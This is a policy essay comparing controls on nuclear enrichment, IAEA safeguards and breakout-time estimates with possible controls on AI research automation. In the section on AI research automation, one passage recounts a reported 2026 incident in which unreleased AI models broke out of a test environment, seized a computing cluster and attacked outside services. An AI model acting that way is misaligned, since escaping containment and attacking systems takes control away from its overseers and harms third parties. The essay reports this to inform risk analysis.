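# Precedents for regulating enabling technologies, and what they suggest for AI research automation

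## What it means to regulate an enabling technology

A law against using nuclear weapons and a rule on who may run an enrichment plant, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, both aim to prevent a nuclear attack. The rule restricts one of the means of an attack, so it applies long before any attack happens, and mostly to people who want to make reactor fuel. Restricting a means of harm is an odder thing for a government to do than banning the harm, since the people bound by the restriction have usually done nothing wrong and never will. Governments still restrict such means, including nuclear fuel, machine tools, virus research, gun parts and bank borrowing. In 2026 the question of whether to do so has come up for AI research, as AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors.

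An *enabling technology* is a material, machine, method, file or body of knowledge that makes a harm easier, faster or larger without being the harm itself. The *end harm* is the injury that a regime ultimately aims to prevent, such as a nuclear attack, a pandemic or a banking crisis. Some enabling technologies are tied to one end harm, as uranium centrifuges are to nuclear attack. Others are *amplifiers*, which cause no harm alone but enlarge or speed up harms that start elsewhere. For example, debt does not cause a bank's loans to go bad, but enough of it turns losses that would have meant a poor year into a collapse.

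Nearly everything in this field is *dual-use*, meaning that it has both legitimate and dangerous uses, but officials and scholars define the term differently. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, compares several definitions. The European Commission's is based on the item and covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. A 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences bases its definition on the user, since the same biological technique can serve medicine or bioterrorism. A group at the University of Maryland also included research that might do harm by accident. An official using an item-based definition can write a list and check shipments against it, while one using a user-based definition has to find out who wants the technology and why. If the definition includes accidents, good intentions are not grounds for an exemption.

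Two more terms concern the design of rules. A *chokepoint* is a step in production that few actors can supply and that is hard to bypass. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of something harder to measure. A speed limit, for example, uses speed as a proxy for danger. A recent example in AI is pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model can compress text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a good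 deal in what they can do. Most proxies have a gap of this sort, and people who have a reason to look for such gaps tend to find them.

### Where a regulator can act

A harm that depends on technology has something like a supply chain, and a regulator can step in at any of six points along it.

| Point of action | Nuclear weapon | Harmful use of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Natural uranium | Data, electricity, skilled staff |
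| Equipment | Centrifuges and the precision tools that make their parts | AI chips and the machines that make them |
| Knowledge | Centrifuge and weapon designs | Training methods and algorithms |
| The activity itself | Enriching uranium | Training a model, or having AI systems do the research |
| Finished product | The weapon | The trained model |
| Use | Detonation | A cyberattack, for instance |

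Most real regimes cover several of these points at once. In the AI column, a trained model, unlike a bomb, is both product and equipment, because its owner can use it to help build the next model.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, condense the sequence into a "Misuse Chain". An actor acquires capabilities and misuses them, the misuse causes harm by some route, and society responds. Their toxin-design example shows why it matters which link regulators target. In 2021 two researchers took a machine-learning program for drug discovery and reversed the setting that penalized toxicity. Within a few hours, a 2015 MacBook had generated a list of over 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. The software and data were public, so the computing step offers regulators no chokepoint. But someone must make a toxin before it can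 harm anyone, and that takes ingredients and services from companies that can screen their orders. Anderljung and Hazell therefore expect controls on the chemistry to matter more than controls on the model.

Chokepoints also become less effective over time. In the preface to Harris's volume, Robert Rosner observes that high-precision manufacturing tools have become commodity products, and that a well-funded terrorist group could now afford a complete workshop of them.

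### What a control on means changes

A little arithmetic makes the effect of acting early easier to see. For one actor and one kind of harm over a given period:

*expected harm = P(acquisition) × P(use, given acquisition) × severity*

Expected harm is the product of three factors: the chance that an actor acquires the means, the chance that it then uses them, and the severity of the damage if it does. Controls on means reduce the chance of acquisition, deterrence reduces the chance of use, and vaccines, shelters and software patches reduce severity. If an actor has a 20 percent chance of acquiring a weapon and, once it has the weapon, a 5 percent chance of using it in an attack that would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll is 0.2 × 0.05 × 100,000, or 1,000 deaths. Halving any one of the factors lowers the toll to 500, so the case for acting early, at the acquisition stage, has to rest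 on use and severity being harder to reduce.

The factors also interact, so a control can look successful because fewer groups acquire the technology, even when it doesn't reduce the expected harm. Suppose ten groups want a dangerous machine and one of them means to do harm with it. A licensing rule that turns away five of the nine harmless groups halves the rate of acquisition, but it also doubles the chance that any given owner is the dangerous one, from one in ten to one in five. The expected harm stays the same.

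Time also matters, because a control may delay acquisition without preventing it, and a chance that is small over two years can be close to certainty over twenty. The AI policy researcher Toner bases an objection to nonproliferation on this point in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She calls the gap between the most advanced AI models and the wider spread of similar ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society can see what bad actors will soon be able to do and prepare for it. If she is right, the main value of delaying acquisition is that it gives other people time to reduce severity, and a government that restricts access but does nothing else wastes that time.

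### Why act early, and what it costs

Most legal enforcement happens after the fact. Police look for people who have committed crimes, and courts award damages to people who have already suffered a loss. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) explains the advantages of this approach. If officials do not know how dangerous an act is, they can base the penalty on the injury it actually causes, whereas banning the act in advance requires them to guess the danger. Carrying a gun is one of Shavell's examples. A state that cannot tell who will go on to threaten somebody may do better to punish those who brandish their guns than to stop everyone from carrying one.

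A standard reason to act earlier anyway is that the end harm may be irreversible. Penalties after the fact can compensate victims and encourage others to take care, but neither is much use after a nuclear strike. Anderljung and Hazell add that nuclear weapons are difficult to defend against and that threatening retaliation risks escalation, so states restrict access where they can.

The other standard reason is that the threat of a lawsuit may not deter the person who causes the harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) includes two versions of this problem among the factors for choosing between lawsuits and prior regulation. The injurer may be unable to pay for the full harm, or may never be sued. Shavell's later chapter gives the example of an act that is worth 50 to the person who commits it and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected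 harm is 100, so society is better off without the act. If he has to pay only when harm occurs, he is deterred only if he owns at least 500, because a 10 percent chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. If he has to pay every time he commits the act, whether or not it causes harm, assets of 50 are enough to deter him.

Under the harm-based rule, deterring someone requires that their assets at least equal the benefit divided by the probability of harm, so the assets required grow without limit as the harm gets rarer. At one chance in 10,000, the same person would need assets of 500,000. Rare catastrophes are therefore about the worst case for penalties after the fact, even apart from the question of who could pay for the damage from a pandemic. A rule on means avoids this problem by making an earlier act, such as running an enrichment plant without a license, an offense itself. It also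 covers suppliers, who, unlike terrorists, have a business to lose.

Deterrence works better in some fields than in others. Harris thinks it has limited value against biological and cyber attacks, where victims may be unable to identify the attacker, but credits deterrence, defense and reprisal with a major part in preventing the use of nuclear weapons for almost seventy years. This doesn't quite fit the theory, because by Rosner's account governments agree most on restricting access to nuclear technology. Cost is probably part of the explanation. Shavell compares a reservoir, which a fence protects more cheaply than a ring of guards, with road traffic, where prevention would require a police officer in every car. A chokepoint makes prevention cheaper because there is less to guard.

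Restricting a technology to prevent misuse can also prevent legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and score it by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio, as written in their formula, measures how much more the rule reduces misuse than legitimate use, though their verbal definition inverts the ratio. If the product is above 1, the rule prevents more harm than it destroys value.

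Suppose there is one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and it does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. The Value Ratio is 0.1, and a rule that prevents half the misuse is worthwhile only if legitimate users lose less than 5 percent of what they gain. If each misuse were a hundred times worse, the ratio would be 10, and a rule that stopped only 5 percent of the misuse could justify the loss of almost half the legitimate value. This is the reasoning behind blunt controls on catastrophic technologies. It also makes it easy to overdo them, because the answer depends on an estimate of severity that nobody has had the chance to check.

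Controls on capabilities tend to be blunt, as Anderljung and Hazell concede, because having a capability is weaker evidence of someone's purposes than how they have used it. The beneficial uses these controls block can include safety research, because academics without access to advanced AI models cannot examine them for flaws.

### AI research automation

*AI research automation* is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development (R&D). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts as AI R&D any scientific or engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, from collecting data and devising training procedures to designing chips. This work can be automated to different degrees. At the low end, an engineer has a model find a bug. One employee of a leading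 AI company told the workshop that he was using AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. At the high end, AI systems drive the entire process, choosing the hypotheses as well as writing the code. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. The early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow the first machine smarter than a human.

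The leading companies have already passed the modest end of AI research automation. According to Anthropic's figures for August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1 percent early in the year, though none of it with full autonomy (reported for Reuters in Soni 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times (reported in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

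A model does no direct harm by writing a training script, but such work is comparable to enrichment because of the dangers it could bring closer. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, responds to a July letter in which over 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for the means to pace automated AI research. The report describes two routes to danger. Automation could bring forward risks that would otherwise arrive later, perhaps much later, and it could reduce human oversight. The risks are cyber and biological attacks for which defenses are not ready, loss of control over AI systems, and a concentration of power in whichever company pulls ahead. IFP recounts a loss of control in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services.

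AI research automation is thus an amplifier, and it fits the formula for expected harm less neatly than a centrifuge does. Enrichment raises the chance of acquiring one kind of weapon, whereas faster AI research could raise the chance of acquisition for several kinds of attack at once. It could also raise severity by leaving defenders less time. For loss of control, nobody has to intend harm, so the middle factor becomes the chance that a system escapes its owners' control, given that they have built it. The legitimate value at stake is also large, and includes new medicines and some of the defenses.

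The size of the effect is disputed. Toner and colleagues report that workshop participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress towards high degrees of automation and the other an early plateau. Some observers consider it no more unusual than the move from paper to spreadsheets. New data may not settle the dispute, because each camp starts from different assumptions about how AI research works. By Shavell's reasoning, this uncertainty is a reason to wait, while harms that are irreversible, or that no defendant could pay for, are reasons not to. Governments have faced that combination before, with centrifuges, viruses and debt. The question is which features of those cases allowed a control on means to work, and whether AI research automation shares them.

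## Controls on uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing

Nuclear fuel is the oldest of these cases and the one governments control most elaborately. A nuclear weapon needs *fissile material*, whose atoms split when struck by neutrons and release more neutrons, which split other atoms. In practice, this material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large industrial effort. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so most enrichment plants separate the two by their slight difference in weight. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the heavier molecules drift outward. One centrifuge separates very little, so operators link large numbers of them in *cascades*, with each stage feeding the next. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons.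 Operators must then extract it chemically from the intensely radioactive fuel, a step called *reprocessing*.

Acton (2016), in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, a chapter of Harris's volume, estimates that developing enrichment on a useful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen designs. Scholars disagree about whether terrorists could build a working bomb from stolen fissile material, but most agree that terrorists could not make the material themselves. Obtaining fissile material is therefore the main obstacle to building a bomb, and nearly every nuclear control restricts who can produce it or tracks where it goes.

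Civilian nuclear power uses the same kinds of plants as weapons programs. Most reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent. Uranium above 20 percent counts as highly enriched, and weapon designers want 80 percent or more. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons material if their operators feed the product back in or rearrange the cascades, and reaching 20 percent takes most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. Some countries also reprocess spent fuel to recover plutonium for use in reactors. Experts dispute how well plutonium from power reactors would work in a weapon, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, treats almost all plutonium as usable.

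### The 1946 plan for international ownership

The first and most radical proposal for dealing with this was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It began early that year, when the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, for a policy on atomic energy. Acheson brought in a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

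*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended that nations and their citizens lose the legal right to carry out "intrinsically dangerous" activities, which an international Atomic Development Authority would take over. Everything else would stay open to national and private research. The report rejected a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and rely on inspectors to enforce the ban. It argued that if each nation ran its own enrichment plants, each would fear that the others were preparing to make bombs and would want to be ready first, and that inspectors could not police this competition.

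International ownership would have made verification much easier, because any enrichment plant owned by a state would have been a violation. When states may enrich for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a plant has to work out what its owners intend. But the plan depended on a clear line between dangerous and safe activities, which people questioned immediately. One proposal was to make material safe by "denaturing" it, which meant mixing in other isotopes that would make it hard to use in a bomb. According to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release issued twelve days after the plan was published, denaturing had raised so many questions that General Leslie Groves had convened leading Manhattan Project scientists to consider how much protection it offered.

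The financier Bernard Baruch took a revised version to the United Nations that June, where Soviet opposition defeated it. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto penalties for violations. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the weapons banned first. The plan was meant to end the rivalry between nations, but it needed the rivals' agreement to take effect.

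The Acheson-Lilienthal Report concluded correctly that inspection could not prevent a determined state from making weapons. But Acton also faults it for overlooking the possibility that the risk of exposure might deter such a state, even though its own scheme relied on deterrence for enforcement. The system that governments eventually built depends on that deterrent effect.

### The treaty bargain

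After 1946 the United States refused to share any nuclear technology. President Eisenhower reversed this policy in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He offered nuclear material and know-how to countries that accepted conditions. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) turned that exchange into a general bargain, in which states that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promised never to acquire one.

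Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material, and forbids any party to export nuclear material or specialized equipment unless inspections will apply. Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. All parties, including those with nuclear weapons, promise in Article VI to work towards disarmament. In a 1969 memorandum to Henry Kissinger, a US official called that promise "an essentially hortatory statement". Many states without nuclear weapons took it more seriously, and they now cite the lack of disarmament when they refuse stricter inspections.

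The treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing by name, and governments have argued for decades about whether it gives states a right to them. Most states hold that the treaty bans only the manufacture of weapons, so the inalienable right covers everything short of that as long as inspectors can see it. The United States reads the right more narrowly, and can point out that Article IV ties it to peaceful purposes and to the ban on acquiring weapons, neither of which guarantees every country every step of fuel production. The broad reading fits the text more simply, and the standard inspection agreement sets no limit on what a state may build if it declares its material. In practice, a country can lawfully come very close to a bomb, which is what Acheson's consultants wanted to prevent.

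### Counting the material

IAEA inspections, known as *safeguards*, are at heart a form of bookkeeping. Each state declares what nuclear material it holds, and inspectors check samples of it against the records. The method works because, outside a reactor, the quantity of each isotope stays the same apart from slow and predictable decay. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must come out again in the product or the waste. For any plant over a given period:

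*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If nobody has taken any material, the answer should be zero, but it is never exactly zero because all measurements have errors. The agency therefore needs a standard for how large a loss matters. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary calls this the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the agency cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a bomb.

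| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, as a pure compound such as an oxide | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The times in the last column assume that the state has already built and tested the rest of the bomb. The agency bases its timeliness goals on these times, because inspectors should discover a loss before the state can use the material. Inspectors therefore need to visit a stock of reactor fuel only occasionally, but plutonium metal could be made into bomb parts within ten days, so it needs almost continuous monitoring.

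The significant quantities are proxies, and critics think they are too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the values by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kilogram for plutonium and 3 kilograms for highly enriched uranium. It also shows how much the count depends on the enrichment category. A stock of 375 kilograms of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent contains about 75 kilograms of uranium-235 and counts as one significant quantity. Further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, or nearly three significant quantities.

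The thresholds have stayed the same partly because there is a limit to what member states will pay for inspections. Moore explains that halving the plutonium value would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is already short of funds.

Even a loss of 8 kilograms is hard to detect at a large plant. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. The balance would not reveal a theft of 8 kilograms. To catch it 95 percent of the time, with false alarms at most 5 percent of the time, inspectors would need a standard error of about 8 ÷ 3.3, or 2.4 kilograms, which is 0.03 percent of the plant's annual throughput. Calculating the balance more often helps, as do cameras and seals, but Acton still lists accounting at big plants among the agency's difficult technical problems.

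A more basic limit is that bookkeeping covers only the material that states declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared facilities. The drafters of the original system had apparently assumed that nobody could hide a program that large. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which states declare more and inspectors can visit more places at short notice, including sites with no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington advocacy group, counts 144 states that have ratified one. The protocol remains voluntary, and several states with significant nuclear programs have declined it.

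Specialists compare safeguards to burglar alarms because they can detect violations but cannot physically prevent them. Safeguards deter violations only if someone responds to what they detect. Inspectors gathered enough evidence for the IAEA's board to find North Korea, Iran and Syria in breach of their agreements, yet North Korea still tested a weapon in 2006. The board made no formal finding against South Korea or Egypt, whose significant violations came to light in 2004 and 2005. The United States worked hard to protect South Korea, its ally. Acton concludes that responding to violations has been a bigger problem than detecting them.

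### Controlling the suppliers

Inspection does not determine who gets the technology in the first place. In 1971 a group of exporting countries, the Zangger Committee, began working out which items Article III covered. It produced a *trigger list*, so called because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards.

India exposed the gaps in these controls in May 1974, when it exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it, and India had separated the plutonium in its own plant. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its trigger list carries stricter conditions than the Zangger Committee's. Recipients must physically protect the material and, unless they are recognized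 nuclear-weapon states, accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not only on the imported items. The group keeps a separate list for equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had long promised only "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 2011, after more than seven years of negotiation, they agreed on a firmer rule: suppliers should authorize these exports only to states that have both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. States that don't yet have the protocol may qualify through a regional accounting system, which suits Argentina and Brazil because they run one together. The group's rules are at most politically binding, and China has agreed to supply reactors to Pakistan in violation of them.

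The United States adds its own conditions. Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act requires a formal agreement before any major nuclear trade, and the partner must get American consent before enriching or reprocessing material that the agreement covers. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates went further and gave up both activities, a commitment that became known as the "gold standard". The United States could ask for promises that the NPT does not contain because it sold reactors and fuel, but it had this leverage only over countries that wanted to buy them.

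These controls worked partly because so few suppliers existed. Acton counts 15 states that operated an enrichment or reprocessing plant in 2013. The designs had fewer owners still. Even the enrichment plants in the United States and France use centrifuges from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, which supplies them as "black boxes" so that the operators cannot learn how they work. Acton judges that safeguards are part of the reason weapons have spread much more slowly than nuclear technology, and that export controls almost certainly slowed the secret programs that came to light after 1991. We cannot test what would have happened without these measures, and alliances and security guarantees surely also helped to limit the spread of weapons.

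### Where the controls fail

Exceptions have weakened the rules. The United States gave Japan advance consent to reprocess used fuel for its power program, and France supplied an industrial-scale plant. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to waive its full-safeguards requirement for India, although the group was formed in response to India's nuclear test. The Bush administration had argued that its nuclear deal with India would bring sales for American reactor builders, but according to the Arms Control Association, no US company has sold India a reactor since. There may have been a good case for each exception, but each also gave other countries a reason to ask why they should accept stricter terms.

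Technology has weakened these controls. Reactors are large and conspicuous, but a centrifuge plant can fit into a small site or be built underground. Finding hidden plants is probably the IAEA's hardest technical task. Material accounting doesn't help much, because a state with a secret plant can also feed it from a secret supply of uranium.

More and more countries can do without foreign suppliers. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea built their centrifuges from stolen Urenco designs, some of which passed through the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. According to Acton, the physicist Scott Kemp thinks theft will matter less in future. The technology needed for a bomb has not advanced in half a century, while ordinary industry has improved almost everywhere, and about 110 states can now make some of the components on the Suppliers Group's lists. The chokepoint is therefore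 weakening, even if every supplier in the group honours its commitments.

The controls can also miss a new technology that one of their sponsors creates. In 2006 General Electric acquired the rights to SILEX, an Australian process for enriching uranium with lasers. GE Hitachi, the joint venture that took it over, promoted SILEX plants as smaller than centrifuge plants and less energy-intensive, but these features would also make a secret plant harder to find. Commercial success might also encourage other countries to develop their own laser enrichment. Consumers stood to gain little, since enrichment typically accounts for no more than 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity.

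Acton does not think it was obvious whether Washington should have granted the license, since the Australian company might have taken the process elsewhere if it had been refused. He complains that nobody in the US government tried to weigh the question. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses plants, considered only whether GE Hitachi could protect classified information, and left everything else to the president and Congress. An earlier government assessment had covered the transfer of the technology from Australia but not the effects of commercializing it. GE Hitachi did write its own assessment of the wider risk, but it was reportedly only seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

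The commission granted the license in September 2012. The following June it rejected a request from the American Physical Society to require such assessments in future, although lawyers at the Congressional Research Service had concluded that the commission could reasonably claim that authority. By March 2016, GE Hitachi had still not decided whether to build the plant. American officials had no procedures for deciding whether to develop a new technology, though they had detailed ones for exporting a known technology.

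### New claims to enrichment in 2026

The sharpest current dispute is over Saudi Arabia. On July 22, 2026, the United States announced a nuclear cooperation agreement that opens a path to enrichment on Saudi soil. According to the Arms Control Association, the two governments will spend two years studying the idea. If both then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5 percent and, after another study, to as much as 20 percent. The United States might build the plant as a "black box", which would deny Saudi Arabia access to the technology inside. The United States has never before transferred enrichment technology, even in black-box form, to a state without nuclear weapons.

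The agreement also drops the demand for an Additional Protocol. A bilateral arrangement will let IAEA inspectors visit at 24 hours' notice, but only at sites involved in cooperation with the United States. That would help inspectors catch Saudi Arabia diverting material from a declared plant, but it would do much less to help them find an undeclared one, which is the problem that Iraq exposed. This matters because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible".

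The administration argues in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) that the deal meets the highest nonproliferation standards and gives American companies access to a large market. Supporters add that if Washington refuses, Russia or China will sell Saudi Arabia the technology with fewer conditions. The Arms Control Association doubts this because neither country has done so yet, both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Russia prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of the reactors it builds. China's dealings with Pakistan are a reason not to rely too heavily on the group's rules. Still, an American sale without an Additional Protocol would make those rules harder to defend to anyone else.

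By law, the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement takes effect after a review period unless Congress blocks it. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in December, though the Democratic majorities elected in November could obstruct it later through legislation, oversight and budgets. President Trump has also insisted that Saudi Arabia first recognize Israel by joining the Abraham Accords, but the agreement's text does not include this condition.

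Other governments are already comparing their own terms with Saudi Arabia's. The Saudi agreement came while the United States was pressing Iran to give up its enriched uranium (de Guzman, 2026, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*). South Korea, which has a large nuclear industry, had earlier asked for advance consent to enrich and reprocess but failed to get it (Kim, 2026, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean Uranium Enrichment*). Trump dropped the long-standing American opposition to South Korean enrichment in November 2025, and the two countries are now negotiating its scope, without any transfer of US technology. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) used the Saudi deal to argue that South Korea should be allowed more.

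The United Arab Emirates may have the strongest claim to renegotiate, because its 2009 agreement, the original "gold standard," lets it reopen the terms if another country in the region gets better ones.

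## Nuclear latency and breakout time as measures of danger

Several governments now want more freedom to enrich uranium. Anyone who wants to limit such a capacity has to judge how dangerous it is before its owner misuses it. Nuclear officials mostly do this by estimating how long a state would need to get from what it has now to a weapon, and they treat a shorter time as a greater danger.

*Nuclear latency* is how much of the capacity to build a nuclear weapon a state has before it builds one. Japan's latency is high because it has built enrichment and reprocessing plants for its power industry. *Breakout time* covers only the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It excludes *weaponization*, the work of turning that material into an explosive device. For the implosion design that Iran pursued until 2003, weaponization means converting uranium gas to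 metal, shaping the metal into a core and surrounding it with explosives that compress it evenly. Fitting the device to a missile takes additional time.

A state can do much of the weaponization work while its centrifuges are running. The total time to build a weapon is then close to that of the longer task, so breakout time is a good guide to it only when producing the fissile material takes longer than weaponization. This was true of Iran in 2003 but no longer by 2025.

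### Calculating the work

Breakout time rests on a physical unit that anyone can calculate, which AI research, for one, does not have. The *separative work unit* (SWU) measures the effort needed to enrich uranium. It starts from a value function:

*V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))*

Here x is the share of uranium-235 in a batch, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture and rises as the batch gets purer in either isotope. Physicists chose this form because it makes a centrifuge's yearly output of work roughly the same whatever the enrichment of the gas inside it, so the work of different stages can simply be added up. The work for a whole plant is then:

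*SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf)*

F is the mass of uranium fed in, P the mass of enriched product and W the mass of waste, known as *tails*, all in kilograms. The terms xf, xp and xw are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The formula subtracts the value of the uranium fed in from the combined value of the product and tails. Total uranium and uranium-235 are both conserved, so F = P + W and F = P × (xp − xw) / (xf − xw).

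Uranium enriched to 90 percent contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA's significant quantity, in every 27.8 kilograms. A state could make that amount from natural uranium, leaving tails of 0.3 percent uranium-235, or from uranium already enriched to 60 percent, leaving tails of 20 percent.

| | From natural uranium (0.711%) | From 60 percent uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Feed, F | 6,067.3 kg | 48.65 kg |
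| Tails, W | 6,039.5 kg | 20.85 kg |
| P·V(xp) | 27.8 × 1.7578 = 48.9 | 27.8 × 1.7578 = 48.9 |
| W·V(xw) | 6,039.5 × 5.7713 = 34,855.8 | 20.85 × 0.8318 = 17.3 |
| F·V(xf) | 6,067.3 × 4.8689 = 29,541.0 | 48.65 × 0.0811 = 3.9 |
| Work required | about 5,364 SWU | about 62 SWU |

The second route takes little more than 1 percent of the work of the first, although 60 percent looks like two-thirds of the way to 90. Enrichment removes uranium-238, and nearly all of it is removed early in the process. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. The next table follows a batch containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as it gets richer, with tails at 0.3 percent throughout.

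| Enrichment | Atoms of uranium-238 per atom of uranium-235 | Mass of the batch | Work so far | Share of the work to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 500 kg | 3,600 SWU | 67% |
| 20% | 4 | 125 kg | 4,790 SWU | 89% |
| 60% | 0.67 | 41.7 kg | 5,230 SWU | 97% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 27.8 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100% |

Ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to just under 5 percent, already contains about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. From 60 percent, about 130 SWU remain if the operator strips the tails down to 0.3 percent. A state in a hurry would do better to leave the tails at 20 percent, which halves the remaining work but requires about 7 kilograms more feed.

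How many days the enrichment work takes depends on the number of centrifuges and the output of each. The Princeton physicist Goldston, in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculates from IAEA data that a cascade of 175 IR-6 machines, one of Iran's advanced models, delivers 912 SWU a year. Starting from uranium enriched to 60 percent, one such cascade needs 62.3 ÷ 912 × 365, or about 25 days, to make enough material for a bomb. Starting from natural uranium, it would need almost six years. Ten cascades at Iran's Fordow plant held 1,660 of these machines in early 2025. At 5 SWU a year each, they could have made the material in under three days from 60 percent, or in about eight months from natural uranium. These estimates exclude the time operators lose rearranging pipes and starting up.

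### The one-year target

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) made breakout time a negotiating target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the deal's limits meant that, for at least ten years, Iran would have needed at least a year to make enough material for one weapon at its declared plants. The deal restricted centrifuge capacity and capped the enriched stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, at 3.67 percent enrichment. That much gas holds about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium.

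American intelligence agencies thought in 2015 that weaponization would also take about a year and that Iran could do it while producing the material, so a year was a fair estimate of the time to a bomb as well. An earlier version of the same report, which the Congressional Research Service issued in April 2026, quotes Jon Wolfsthal, an official in the Obama White House, as saying that the one-year target was meant to leave time "to generate an international response". The target measured how much warning other governments would have, but not whether they would act on it.

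President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019, and in February 2021 it stopped the extra monitoring, including the Additional Protocol. It started enriching uranium to 60 percent that April. By March 2022 the US State Department put breakout time at as little as one week. Officials also said that returning to the deal would no longer restore the full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. It is harder for a government to undo that experience than to ship uranium abroad or dismantle machines.

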